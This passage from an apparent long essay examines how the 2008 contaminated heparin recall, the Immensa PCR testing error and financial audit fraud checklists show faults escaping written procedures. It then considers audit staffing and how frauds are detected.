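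Quality-control staff could therefore follow every step correctly and still pass a contaminated batch. Since the contaminant doesn't occur in nature, somebody had to make it, presumably because it was cheaper than heparin. Anyone wanting to sell a substitute could look up the official tests it had to pass, because they were public.

### From a children's hospital to a national recall

On November 19, 2007, patients at a children's hospital in Missouri began having allergic-type reactions within minutes of starting dialysis. Their faces swelled, their hearts raced and their blood pressure fell. By mid-January, four children had had eight reactions. A hospital worker told the state health department, which told the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on January 7. CDC's *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008) describes what happened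 next.

CDC staff used kidney specialists' email lists to ask whether anyone had seen similar reactions. Two days later, a dialysis supply company told CDC about roughly 50 reactions in six states. CDC alerted the FDA the same day, and on January 17 Baxter, the company that had sold the heparin, recalled nine batches. Four days later, a patient reacted to heparin from a recalled batch that had not yet been removed.

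The recall came 59 days after the first known reaction, and CDC heard nothing for the first 49. The hospital had seen only four affected patients, which made it hard to recognise a national problem. A second supply company had learned of reactions at several clinics as early as December 10, but CDC's account doesn't explain what the company did with the information.

Heparin rarely causes such reactions, and in earlier outbreaks the cause had often been the dialysis filter or the gas used to sterilise it. In this outbreak, patients had used filters from four different companies, but 61 of the first 65 confirmed or probable cases involved Baxter's heparin.

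To collect those cases, CDC staff had to write a procedure for reporting a fault that nobody had identified. They defined a case by what happened to the patient, such as swelling of the lips, or breathlessness together with low blood pressure. Clinics could therefore report a reaction without a theory about its cause.

*Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom and colleagues, 2008) describes how investigators then compared 21 dialysis facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that hadn't. All 21 had Baxter's heparin, but only one of the 23 did. The investigators also tested unopened vials, which clinic staff could not have contaminated. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 98.5% of the reactions for which batch information was known occurred in facilities that had contaminated heparin.

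### How chemists found the contaminant

Chemists who identified the contaminant concluded in *Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate is a major contaminant in Heparin* that traditional tests could not distinguish affected batches from unaffected ones. Nuclear magnetic resonance could. It uses a strong magnetic field to draw signals from the atoms in a sample, and because an atom's signal depends on its neighbours, the contaminant produced signals that pure heparin doesn't. Capillary electrophoresis, which uses an electric field to separate molecules in a narrow tube, could also distinguish the batches.

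Takashi Kei Kishimoto and colleagues found that the contaminant activates a set of blood proteins that release substances affecting the blood vessels, according to HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System*. This can make people ill by causing their blood pressure to drop sharply.

The US Pharmacopeia added both detection methods to the official tests in June 2008. In 2009 it also replaced the sheep-plasma test with one that measures heparin's action through a particular blood protein, on which the contaminant has little effect. The changes can catch more than this one contaminant, because magnetic resonance can reveal other foreign substances if there is enough of them and their signals differ from heparin's.

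Blossom and colleagues counted 152 reactions in 113 patients. The number of deaths is much less certain. Drug Store News' *Tainted heparin batches the cause of 200 drug reactions in United States* (2008) attributes 81 deaths to the contaminant. MIT News reported more cautiously that dozens of patients died after receiving the tainted drug. Many people who receive heparin are already seriously ill, so a death after a dose doesn't prove that the dose caused it.

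### The wrong threshold at Immensa

The Immensa laboratory set up a working PCR test wrongly. During the pandemic, many people in England who tested positive on a quick lateral flow test then had a PCR test to confirm the result. A PCR test copies genetic material from the virus until there is enough to measure. Laboratory staff set a threshold for what counts as positive, and if it is too strict, infected people get negative results.

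NHS Test and Trace, the government's testing service, hired Immensa, a private company, to process some of its PCR tests. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which absorbed Test and Trace in October 2021, concluded in its *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* that Immensa's staff had set the thresholds incorrectly. Between September 2 and October 12, the laboratory processed 417,000 tests and reported 9,000 positives, when UKHSA would have expected about 52,000. UKHSA later reduced its estimate of the false negatives from 43,000 to about 39,000. Even by the lower estimate, the laboratory missed roughly four out of five infected samples.

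People who wrongly thought they were free of the virus had less reason to stay at home. ITV News' *Investigators estimate 20 deaths and 55,000 infections linked to blunder in Wolverhampton* (2022) gives the estimated harm in its title. These figures are less certain than the number of tests because they cover infections and deaths that correct results might have prevented.

The published evidence doesn't show whether Immensa's staff failed to follow the procedure. UKHSA's investigators examined the government's oversight rather than Immensa's conduct, and the company answered their questions only in writing because of legal proceedings. They don't report what threshold Immensa's instructions specified. Staff departed from the instructions if that threshold was right, but may have followed them perfectly if it was wrong.

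### Paper checks and a daily figure that nobody had to act on

The evidence about the government's checks is much clearer, and it includes both departures from the procedure and gaps in it. Test and Trace was supposed to complete a 34-item audit before a laboratory started work. During an earlier contract with Immensa, a manager approved the Wolverhampton laboratory by email before the audit was complete, on condition that the missing documents arrived the following week. The laboratory processed samples for months before anyone completed the audit in August 2021, just before the second contract began.

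By then staff had marked all 34 items as approved, but the procedure didn't define what a laboratory had to do to pass each one. Staff relied on documents and didn't visit the site. They approved the item on accreditation, an independent assessment of a laboratory's competence, even though Immensa wasn't accredited. Immensa had applied for accreditation for its private work, but by August 2021 that application covered a different PCR system from the one that later produced the wrong results.

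After the investigation, the Royal College of Pathologists (2022) stressed the importance of accredited services led by qualified people. Accreditation might well have made the error less likely, but it can't guarantee that every later setting is correct. In Immensa's own trial of the test, dated August 26, the results agreed perfectly with those from another PCR system and another laboratory. UKHSA couldn't tell whether the trial was too insensitive to reveal the wrong threshold or staff introduced the error afterwards. If staff introduced it afterwards, even an excellent inspection before the laboratory opened could have missed it.

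Once testing started, Test and Trace staff received a daily email giving each laboratory's unusable samples, turnaround time and share of positive results. The email's commentary covered the first two figures, but nobody was actively monitoring the third. On most days Immensa reported less than 1% positive, while UKHSA later calculated that it should have found an average of about 12%. In late September the figure jumped to 18.9% and then fell back to 0.4%, and nobody investigated that either.

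The staff paid little attention to this figure because each laboratory's mix of samples kept changing, and a laboratory that tests healthy care-home workers should find fewer infections than one that tests people with coughs. But Immensa was processing about 10,000 samples a day, so chance could not explain a rate that stayed so low for weeks. A designer could have dealt with the changing mix by comparing similar groups of people across laboratories and deciding how large a difference would require an investigation.

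There had also been a warning during the first contract, in February 2021, when officials in Wales reported that Immensa was finding suspiciously many infections among care-home staff without symptoms. Test and Trace asked Immensa to investigate and passed the company's findings on to the Welsh health service, saying that "Immensa has followed their diagnostic standard operating procedure". This didn't establish whether the results were right. Welsh microbiologists sent a more detailed report in April, and neither side can find a reply.

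This earlier problem was in the opposite direction, and UKHSA didn't establish that the laboratory's results had been wrong then. Still, a proper investigation might have led staff to watch Immensa's positive rate during the second contract.

### Five weeks of conflicting results

The first recorded sign of the false negatives came only six days after the second contract began:

| Date in 2021 | What people noticed | What happened next |
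|---|---|---|
| September 8 | At a Bristol school, 60 of 62 people with positive lateral flow tests had negative PCR results | Regional health staff logged a local incident but didn't tell the national testing incident team |
| September 13 | Swindon's local authority reported similar conflicts | UKHSA could not establish the response |
| September 16 | More callers to the national COVID-19 helpline described conflicting results | The incident team asked the helpline to collect reports |
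| September 22 | Staff at a test site in Weston-super-Mare thought that fewer tests had been positive since their samples started going to Immensa | The team opened a formal incident, but there is no record that anyone investigated Immensa |
| September 23 | Regional staff asked for an investigation of swabbing, lateral flow tests and PCR tests | The next day, Test and Trace told people to rely on PCR results |
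| September 30 | Two people with negative results from Immensa had positive results from another laboratory | UKHSA could not establish the response |
| October 7–8 | Epidemiologists showed that the conflicts were concentrated in certain regions | Senior staff ordered a comparison of laboratories |
| October 12 | Staff found that Immensa's positive rate was exceptionally low | UKHSA suspended testing there |

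*Study‐design in pandemics* reports that, nationally, 8.3% of people who reported a positive home test and then had a PCR test in the last week of August got a negative PCR result. At that rate, about five of the 62 people in Bristol would have had a negative PCR result, but 60 did. No one could tell from these numbers alone which test was wrong, since a faulty batch of lateral flow tests would have produced the same conflict.

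The incident team could have distinguished the two explanations by checking whether the conflicting results followed the batch of lateral flow tests or the PCR laboratory, and by repeating some PCR tests elsewhere. Instead, it concentrated on the lateral flow tests, as its public health advisers recommended. UKHSA's internal review attributed the delay partly to a "steadfast assumption" that the laboratories and PCR tests could not be at fault. PCR is generally more accurate than a lateral flow test, but a particular laboratory can still carry it out incorrectly.

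Officials outside the incident team also looked for the wrong cause. The Week's *Why some PCR results were negative after a positive lateral flow test* reports that UKHSA's chief medical adviser urged people to follow the instructions on their test kits. A virologist in Wales suggested extra mucus during the cold season might be affecting results. Meanwhile, members of the public had alerted journalists to the conflicting results. The national share of positive home tests followed by a negative PCR result reached 17.7% in early October, then fell to 7.4% by the end of the month, after the suspension.

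The staff in Weston-super-Mare had identified the laboratory at fault 20 days before the suspension. They were following a procedure for collecting samples and were not responsible for checking laboratories, but they could compare their results from before and after the change of laboratory. They reported the failure but had no power to send the samples elsewhere. If the wrong results were spread evenly over time, about 19,000 of the 39,000 came after their warning.

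Their warning was hard to pick out among the 8,000 issues the incident team typically logged each month. The laboratory operations staff received the daily figures but weren't involved in discussing the cause until about October 7. ITV News quotes the lead investigator as saying that no single action by Test and Trace would have prevented the error. That may be true, but UKHSA accepts that information already available could have exposed the wrong threshold sooner.

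UKHSA (2022) has since introduced daily monitoring of results by laboratory and region, which makes a similar error easier to notice. It has also linked the team that oversees laboratories more closely with the team that handles incidents, which should make it easier to act on such an error. It now records the reasons for its decisions during an investigation.

### What outsiders knew that laboratory staff didn't

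In the heparin case, quality-control staff saw how a batch behaved in sheep's plasma, while hospital staff saw how patients reacted to it. The quality-control staff could not have learned about those reactions by running the prescribed tests more carefully. The hospital staff's medical expertise surely helped them recognise that the reactions were unusual, but they didn't need to know any of the relevant chemistry.

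A second result from the same person, or a comparison with another laboratory, could reveal Immensa's errors. Someone with a cough and a positive lateral flow test had reason to doubt a negative PCR result, even without scientific training. Immensa's staff did not see patients' symptoms, but they knew how few positives they were reporting, a clue that the quality-control staff testing heparin lacked. UKHSA found no record that Immensa reported any problem.

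The outsiders in these cases had different information, and some had no formal role in checking anything, so the cases don't show that freedom to choose what to check helps people notice more. Freedom mattered more in the investigations that followed. CDC staff could search the whole country for similar cases and compare several possible causes, and the heparin recall came ten days after they heard of the problem. The people who suspected Immensa had to persuade a team that was already investigating other explanations.

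### Why waiting for outsiders is a poor safeguard

People who see the consequences of a fault usually notice it only after it has hurt someone. They also tend to notice harm that is sudden, unusual and close in time to its cause. The heparin reactions were all three, yet most people who received the contaminated drug were probably never noticed. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues think millions of American patients probably received it (*Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, 2014).

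A less distinctive harm could have continued for years. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 heart operations a year and 1% of patients normally die. A contaminant that raised the death rate to 1.2% would cause two extra deaths a year, on top of the usual ten. The number of deaths would commonly vary by about three from year to year anyway, so the surgeons would have little chance of noticing. Across a million operations, however, the same contaminant would kill 2,000 people.

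These two cases are also a biased sample, because a failure that neither the laboratory nor outsiders noticed would not have been investigated. They show that outsiders can catch a fault that laboratory checks miss, but not how often this happens.

Laboratories can learn some of what outsiders notice without waiting for harm. About 9.6% of Immensa's negative results were wrong. If Test and Trace had sent 50 random negative samples to a reliable laboratory, about five would probably have come back positive, and the chance of at least one was over 99%. Fifty is a small number compared with the 10,000 tests Immensa processed each day, and nobody would have needed to suspect the threshold. Test and Trace shared test samples between some laboratories, but its records don't show whether Immensa took part.

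A second laboratory could have detected the contaminated heparin only if it had used a different method from the official tests, such as magnetic resonance, and if somebody had been willing to pay for it when every batch was passing.

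## Fraud checklists in financial auditing

Whoever adulterated the heparin could look up the official tests it had to pass. Managers who falsify their company's accounts have a similar advantage because they can see what the auditors check each year.

### Fraud by people who know the routine

A financial auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are right in all important respects. Accounts may be wrong by mistake, or because managers have deliberately misstated them, for example by recording sales that never took place. Bourke and Van Peursem (2004), in *Detecting Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, cite an analysis of American fraud cases from 1987 to 1997. In 83% of them, regulators linked the chief executive, the finance chief or both to the fraud. Auditors normally rely on explanations from these people. The paper also cites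 research showing that most auditors had never knowingly encountered fraud by management, so they get far less practice at detecting it than a radiologist gets at detecting tumours.

Managers at the American healthcare company HealthSouth hid a fraud by exploiting the threshold above which their auditor treated a transaction as significant. According to the blog FraudBytes (2010), at the fraud's height they created more than 125,000 false transactions a quarter, all below that threshold. If the threshold had been $1,000, entries just below it could have totaled almost $125 million a quarter. A threshold works better against honest mistakes, because people don't deliberately keep those below it.

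An auditor can make such a rule harder to exploit by also testing a random sample of small entries. If one small entry in 100 is false, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one false entry, even if the managers know the sample size. The auditor would still have to recognise the entry as false, and the managers may have forged an invoice to support it.

The same problem affects whole accounts. Auditors can't check everything, so they spend most of their time on the accounts that seem most likely to be wrong. As *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out, managers can respond by misstating the accounts that look safe.

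Audit firms commonly give their staff two kinds of written procedure for detecting fraud. A red-flag checklist names warning signs, such as bonuses that depend on aggressive sales targets, and the auditor ticks those that apply before rating the risk of fraud. A standard audit programme lists the tests to carry out, such as asking customers to confirm what they owe. An auditor can therefore miss fraud either by not suspecting it or by suspecting it and choosing tests that wouldn't reveal it.

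### Auditors with and without the standard tools

In 1989 Karen Pincus published an experiment in which some auditors used a red-flag questionnaire to judge the possibility of fraud and others worked without one. *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* (Wood, 2012) summarises the results. Auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than auditors without it when the company had committed fraud, but the questionnaire made no significant difference to the ratings when the company had not.

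Many of Pincus's respondents may have been unfamiliar with the questionnaire. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99*, notes that only half said they used such questionnaires at work.

Pincus's result concerns only how auditors judge risk. Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, also studied how auditors choose tests. They gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued. Some of the auditors had a standard risk checklist. Some had a standard audit programme, and the rest had to plan their tests without one. Asare and Wright scored the planned tests against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and asked how willing the auditors were to consult a fraud specialist.

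| Tool | Result, compared with auditors who lacked the tool |
|---|---|
| Standard risk checklist | Lower ratings of fraud risk |
| Standard audit programme | Less effective tests for the fraud, and no greater willingness to consult a specialist |

The comparison in the second row comes close to isolating the effect of choosing one's own checks. Both groups were practising auditors working on the same case, but only one group started with somebody else's list of tests. The group without a list planned better tests. However, the auditors with the list were free to depart from it, so they were not purely following a procedure, and nobody carried out the tests to see whether they exposed the fraud.

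The benchmark also concerned a single fraud. A standard programme has to catch many kinds of error, most of them unintentional, and an auditor who improvises might forget to test for them. Asare and Wright's result is good evidence that a standard programme can hinder auditors when fraud is likely, but it doesn't show that an audit firm would be better off without one.

They also found that auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher did not plan better tests, although they were keener to consult a specialist. Getting auditors to notice more risk may therefore do little good unless they also know how to respond. Simon (2008) suggests a reason in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Georgia. An auditor may distrust a company's managers and rate the risk as high without knowing which accounts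 they have falsified, or how.

### Why a checklist might lower suspicion

Auditors may give a few strong warning signs less weight when they appear among many weak or irrelevant ones, an effect psychologists call dilution. Suppose that 1% of companies commit fraud and that an auditor finds two independent warning signs, each five times as common among fraudulent companies as among honest ones. The odds of fraud rise from 1:99 to 25:99, a probability of about 20%. Now suppose the auditor marks "no" for the checklist's 17 other items. If those signs are equally common in both kinds of company, the answers shouldn't change that probability, but somebody who sees two ticks out of 19 could easily feel reassured.

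That reassurance would sometimes be justified. If each of the 17 signs appears in 30% of fraudulent companies and 25% of honest ones, the absence of all 17 reduces the probability of fraud from 20% to about 7%. A lower rating is evidence of bad judgment only if the missing signs are irrelevant or the auditor gives them too much weight.

Wood tested dilution directly, with 140 audit seniors from four large firms. They read about a publisher of college textbooks and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher). In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on ambitious sales goals and the chief executive's family held four of the seven seats on the board. Half of the versions also included irrelevant facts, such as the company having cancelled one of its 11 holidays. Some of the auditors first received a checklist of 19 red flags to complete as they read.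 These are the average ratings:

| Company and information | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |
| High risk, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |

Irrelevant facts lowered the ratings by an average of 0.63 points among auditors with the checklist and raised them by 0.15 among those without it. The ratings don't support Wood's conclusion that the checklist impaired auditors' judgment. Real audits always contain irrelevant facts, so the second and fourth rows matter most. In those rows, auditors with the checklist rated the high-risk company 1.68 points above the low-risk one, compared with 1.23 points for those without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the checklist users were no worse at telling the two companies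 apart.

Wood also did not reproduce Pincus's result. Auditors with the checklist rated the high-risk company about the same as auditors without it when there were irrelevant facts, and higher when there were none. Dilution seems less dependable than earlier research implied. *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors' judgments using a frequency response mode* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) describes the original finding that uninformative evidence made auditors' fraud ratings less extreme, but Wood's auditors without a checklist showed no significant dilution.

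Pincus also suggested that auditors without a questionnaire may have concentrated on the bad signs, while those with one gave more even attention to good, neutral and bad signs. That would fit her results, and it would mean that the even attention people usually want from a checklist contributed to the problem.

Another possibility is that completing a list feels like finishing the job. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, found that auditors often recorded their work on fraud "merely by checking off items" on ready-made lists, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *PCAOB Report* (2007). However, these auditors may have thought hard about each item before ticking it, and a blank page might not help an auditor who never thinks about fraud.

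In Simon's experiment, which had no standard programme, auditors whose tests were mostly irrelevant were more inclined to consult a specialist. They seem to have sensed that something was missing. In Asare and Wright's experiment, auditors with a standard programme planned weaker tests than those without one, but were no more inclined to consult anyone. Using a standard programme may make it harder for auditors to notice that their plan is weak, though neither experiment directly shows what they were thinking.

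Finally, auditors may give less weight to warning signs that their checklist leaves out. Many checklists sort red flags into incentives, opportunities and attitudes, known as the fraud triangle. *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments* (2015) describes an experiment in which 89 auditors used different aids. Those whose aid added a fourth category, whether particular people had the capability to commit fraud, gave higher risk ratings. This suggests that the categories on a list affect what auditors consider. But an extra category might make any company look riskier, and higher ratings are useful only if they go mainly to companies where fraud is more likely.

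### Better lists and better ways to combine the answers

Checklists make auditors consider the same signs at every company, and they let a manager see what a junior colleague looked at. When American standard-setters introduced their list of risk factors in the 1990s, the Journal of Accountancy described it as a more formal version of what a good auditor does instinctively. Such a list is most useful to auditors who have not yet developed that instinct.

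People may also be better at recognising red flags than at combining them. Bourke and Van Peursem describe a statistical model by Bell and Carcello that weighs factors such as rapid growth, weak controls and managers who have lied to the auditors. The model was significantly more accurate than practising auditors at assessing the risk of fraud. Somebody still has to go through a list and record whether each factor is present, but a formula weighs them. Wood proposes much the same division of work.

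Auditors don't necessarily act on a formula's answer, though. Such models tend to produce many false alarms, and Bourke and Van Peursem cite research in which auditors disregarded them and left their planned tests unchanged. They also describe a 1997 experiment in which a computer system took auditors through its reasoning in a dialogue. These auditors distinguished levels of fraud risk better and chose their next steps more consistently than auditors who received only a suggested rating.

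Checklist designers also need to choose the right items. Shipman (2024), in *Study IDs best 'red flags' auditors can use to spot financial fraud*, reports on research into the benchmarks that auditors compare a company's figures with. The most common benchmarks were less effective at identifying fraud than the rarer ones. One reason may be that managers know the common benchmarks and make their figures look normal against them.

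### Prompts to think about what managers want

A designer can change how auditors use red flags instead of adding more. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*, worried that company managers who seem honest might distract auditors from strong incentives and opportunities to cheat. They asked 52 audit managers to assess a company's fraud risk. Some rated attitude, opportunity and incentive separately before giving an overall rating, and the others gave only the overall rating.

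Auditors who made separate ratings were more sensitive to opportunities and incentives than those who did not, but only when these pointed to low risk. When they pointed to high risk, both groups responded equally. The original worry was about dangerous companies, and the separate ratings did not help auditors recognise them.

Simon's analysis covered 85 auditors, who had an average of 32 months' experience and mostly worked for the four largest firms. They all read a version of Asare and Wright's case, with a list of red flags and eight financial ratios. Simon then asked about half of them to note which ratios differed from what they expected, name up to three goals that might lead the managers in the case to commit fraud, and connect the red flags and ratios to those goals.

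In Simon's example of this reasoning, a company has raised its customers' credit limits but has not set aside more money for unpaid bills. Either fact might seem harmless alone. But if the managers badly want to continue a run of rising profits, they may be selling to customers who will never pay and hiding the expected losses.

All the auditors then listed the ways they thought managers might be committing fraud. Simon and an independent coder, who did not know which auditors had received the prompt, counted an idea as relevant if it related to the real fraud.

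| Average per auditor | With the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant ideas | 2.26 | 1.61 |
| All ideas | 4.05 | 3.91 |
| Share of ideas that were relevant | 52% | 40% |
| Minutes spent on the case | 46 | 36 |

The prompt made the ideas better without making the list noticeably longer. But auditors who received it also spent ten more minutes on the case, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. To separate the two effects, Simon could have given another group an equally long task unrelated to managers' goals. Also telling auditors to write down expected ratios before seeing the company's latest figures did not add to the benefit.

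Auditors with more relevant ideas also planned more relevant tests, but the overall risk rating again predicted nothing about the tests. This supports Simon's view that general suspicion isn't enough and auditors need to know how a fraud might work. However, the experiment's design partly creates this link, because auditors were asked for up to three tests per idea, so someone with three relevant ideas could list up to nine tests of them, while someone with one could list only three.

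In *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009) gave auditors a case with a high risk of fraud. The auditors changed the standard tests more effectively if they first considered how the client might be concealing a fraud. Discussing the case in a group also helped, but doing both was not significantly better than doing either alone.

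Simon's prompt is itself a written procedure that auditors followed step by step. It guided their reasoning without specifying what they would find, much as CheckList gave software testers areas to explore but left them to write the tests. All of Simon's auditors also had a list of red flags, so the experiment supports adding a prompt to a list rather than abandoning lists.

### From red flags to team discussion

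The American standards changed in a similar direction. SAS 82, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued in 1997, listed 25 risk factors and required auditors to assess the overall risk of fraud. SAS 99 replaced it in 2002 and required much more specific thinking. The audit team had to hold a brainstorming session about how and where managers might misstate the accounts, question the company's staff about fraud, and choose tests to match the risks it identified. According to Bourke and Van Peursem, international standard-setters then revised their own standard, ISA 240, to take account of SAS 99's basic principles.

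SAS 99 kept the list of red flags but sorted it by the fraud triangle. Moyes counts 42 flags, 17 more than in SAS 82. The standard also includes a warning that these flags don't necessarily indicate fraud.

Some experimental evidence supports the discussions. In Carpenter's *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* (2007), audit teams ended up with fewer ideas overall than their members had produced alone, but more good ones, including some that nobody had thought of beforehand. The teams also rated the risk of fraud higher after talking, especially when fraud was present, which suggests that the discussions made them more accurate and not just more suspicious.

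A leader with well-known preconceptions can cancel out the benefit of good brainstorming, according to NC State's (2010) summary of a field study by Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins. *The Accounting Review* retracted *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (2010), which reported on 150 audit clients and 2,614 auditors, so it no longer counts as evidence.

Practice changed less than the standards did. In 2007, more than four years after SAS 99, the PCAOB found auditors who merely ticked off items. *PCAOB Details Auditor Duties Regarding Fraud Detection* (Hamilton, 2007) reports the board's view that checklists can be useful but that applying the standard mechanically is unlikely to detect much fraud. Several years later, *Problems to Avoid When Brainstorming Fraud Risks* still described brainstorming sessions as a problem for practitioners, and firms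 can reduce a discussion to a checklist item as easily as they can a red flag.

None of these studies shows that auditors caught a larger share of frauds after the change. The experiments measured ratings, ideas and planned tests. Researchers can't easily calculate a real detection rate because nobody knows how many frauds went undiscovered.

The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes research on how managers respond when they learn how auditors think. Managers who learned that their auditors considered how a manager might manipulate the accounts, or even how a manager might react to the audit itself, were less likely to commit fraud than managers who expected a standard audit. But those who committed fraud anyway put more effort into hiding it.

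This could make a successful reform look like a failure. Suppose managers commit 100 frauds a year and auditors catch 30. A less predictable approach then deters 40 frauds, but the remaining 60 are better hidden and auditors catch only 15. Auditors now catch fewer frauds and a smaller share of them (25%, down from 30%), but the number that escape them has dropped from 70 to 45.

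## Audit and inspection staffing: who looks and who decides where

For an audit to be unpredictable to the managers of the company being audited, somebody has to decide where to look, and in most audits that person does little of the checking. Accounting firms staff an audit as a pyramid. A partner signs the opinion and is answerable for it. The firm's managers plan the work with the partner, seniors run it day to day, and junior staff, many only a year or two out of university, do most of the tests, such as matching recorded sales to invoices and delivery notes. Each rank reviews the work of the one below.

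Partners and managers mostly design audit procedures, junior staff mostly follow them, and seniors do some of both. This division of work saves money, because a partner's time costs far more than a junior's, but it separates the people who read the documents from the people who know most about the client. A junior might notice that two suppliers' invoices carry the same telephone number. The partner would probably know what that could mean, but may see only a note that the invoices agreed with the accounts.

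### Comparing audits by rank and workload

If senior people are better at finding errors, audits that use more of their time should be better. Researchers can rarely check this, because few firms release their hours by rank. *The Production of Audit Services* (O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein, 1994) uses these data for 249 audits by one large American firm. The client's size, complexity and risk affected both how many hours the audit took and which ranks worked them.

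That is sensible management, but it makes a simple comparison misleading. Suppose a firm sends most of its senior people to risky clients, and teams with more senior time do better with every kind of client. The invented figures below show audits in which the team missed a serious error.

| | More senior time | Less senior time |
|---|---|---|
| Risky clients | 48 of 400 (12%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
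| Safe clients | 2 of 100 (2%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| All clients | 50 of 500 (10%) | 36 of 500 (7%) |

The better teams look worse overall because they have the harder clients. Researchers can adjust for risks that appear in a company's accounts, such as heavy debt, but not for risks that don't, such as a finance chief's evasive answers to the audit partner.

It isn't clear how far audit firms respond to risk by sending senior people. *Auditors' Perceived Business Risk and Audit Fees* (Bell, Landsman and Shackelford, 2001) studied 422 audits and found that riskier clients paid for more hours but did not pay more per hour. A big shift towards partners would normally have raised the fee per hour.

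The evidence on total hours is stronger. *Audit Effort and Earnings Management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) compares the hours worked on 9,738 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002 with the companies' abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that has not arrived as cash and that ordinary business doesn't seem to explain. Large positive abnormal accruals can mean that managers have inflated the profit. When auditors worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more often positive, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to turn a small loss into a small profit by manipulating their accounts. If auditors spent extra hours on suspicious accounts, long audits would look less effective than they were, so the real benefit of the hours may be larger than the study suggests. But abnormal accruals are only a rough sign of manipulation, and the study offers little evidence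 on who should work the hours.

Workload matters too. Many companies close their books on December 31, which leaves their auditors with a rush early in the year. *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality* (López and Peters, 2012) found larger abnormal accruals where an auditor's work was more bunched together. *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) surveyed more than 700 current and former auditors. On average, respondents worked five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it at the peak of the season. These are opinions about quality, and tired people may misjudge it. Long hours probably do most damage to checks outside the procedure, because a reviewer can see that a junior has skipped a listed test but not that the junior was too tired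 to wonder about a telephone number.

In *What Makes Audit Partners Busy?*, Goodwin and Wu (2016) found no reliable link in Australia between a partner's number of listed clients and the quality of the audits, except during a few years of upheaval in the profession. They argue that firms normally give more clients to partners who can handle them. This selection can hide the effect of a heavier workload, so doubling a particular partner's workload might still lower audit quality.

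Partners differ from juniors in experience, pay, information and authority as well as role, and none of these studies isolates the effect of deciding what to test. The experiment in which auditors planned better tests without a standard fraud programme came closer, but it covered only plans, not completed audits.

### Raising a problem with a superior

American auditing standards require the partner in charge to tell the team to report significant issues to a supervisor. In practice, a report may have to pass through several ranks to reach the partner. If a junior, a senior and a manager each pass on 80% of the problems they learn of, the partner hears of 51% of the problems the junior finds (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

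The superior's behaviour affects the first of those steps. *Team-Oriented Leadership and Auditors' Willingness to Raise Audit Issues* (Nelson, Proell and Randel, 2016) reports three studies of when auditors speak up. Auditors were more willing to raise an issue with a leader who cared about the team's success than with one who seemed focused on personal advancement. This effect doesn't depend on the junior's skill, and a partner who wants to hear bad news can act on it. But being willing to speak up in a study is easier than interrupting a real manager two days before a deadline, so the results are better evidence of what encourages auditors to speak up than of how often they do.

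Juniors may also have good reason to keep quiet. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found that superiors rated an auditor who investigated a reasonable suspicion lower when the work uncovered no misstatement than when it uncovered one. If one oddity in ten turns out to be a real misstatement, a junior who follows up all of them will find no misstatement nine times out of ten, and will spend unbudgeted hours each time.

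This penalty applies mainly when a junior looks for failures outside the procedure. Running a listed test counts as doing the job even if it finds nothing, but a junior has to explain the time spent on a fruitless test of their own. A firm could reduce the penalty by judging whether the suspicion was reasonable given what the junior knew at the time, or by setting aside some hours in every budget for questions that aren't in the programme.

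### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated. The 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for:

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 14% |
| Management review | 13% |
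| External audit | 3% |
| Other ways | 27% |

More than half of the tips came from employees. External auditors found very little, although most of the organisations had them. But half of the cases involved losses of $145,000 or less, which the auditor of a large company may properly consider too small to affect its opinion. Coworkers also see things that an auditor checking a sample of invoices would not.

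The same pattern holds for larger frauds, but it is less lopsided. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17% of the detections, auditors with 10% and the SEC with 7%. Journalists and industry regulators each detected more frauds than auditors did.

All these shares count only detected frauds, so they can't show what fraction of all frauds external auditors catch or deter.

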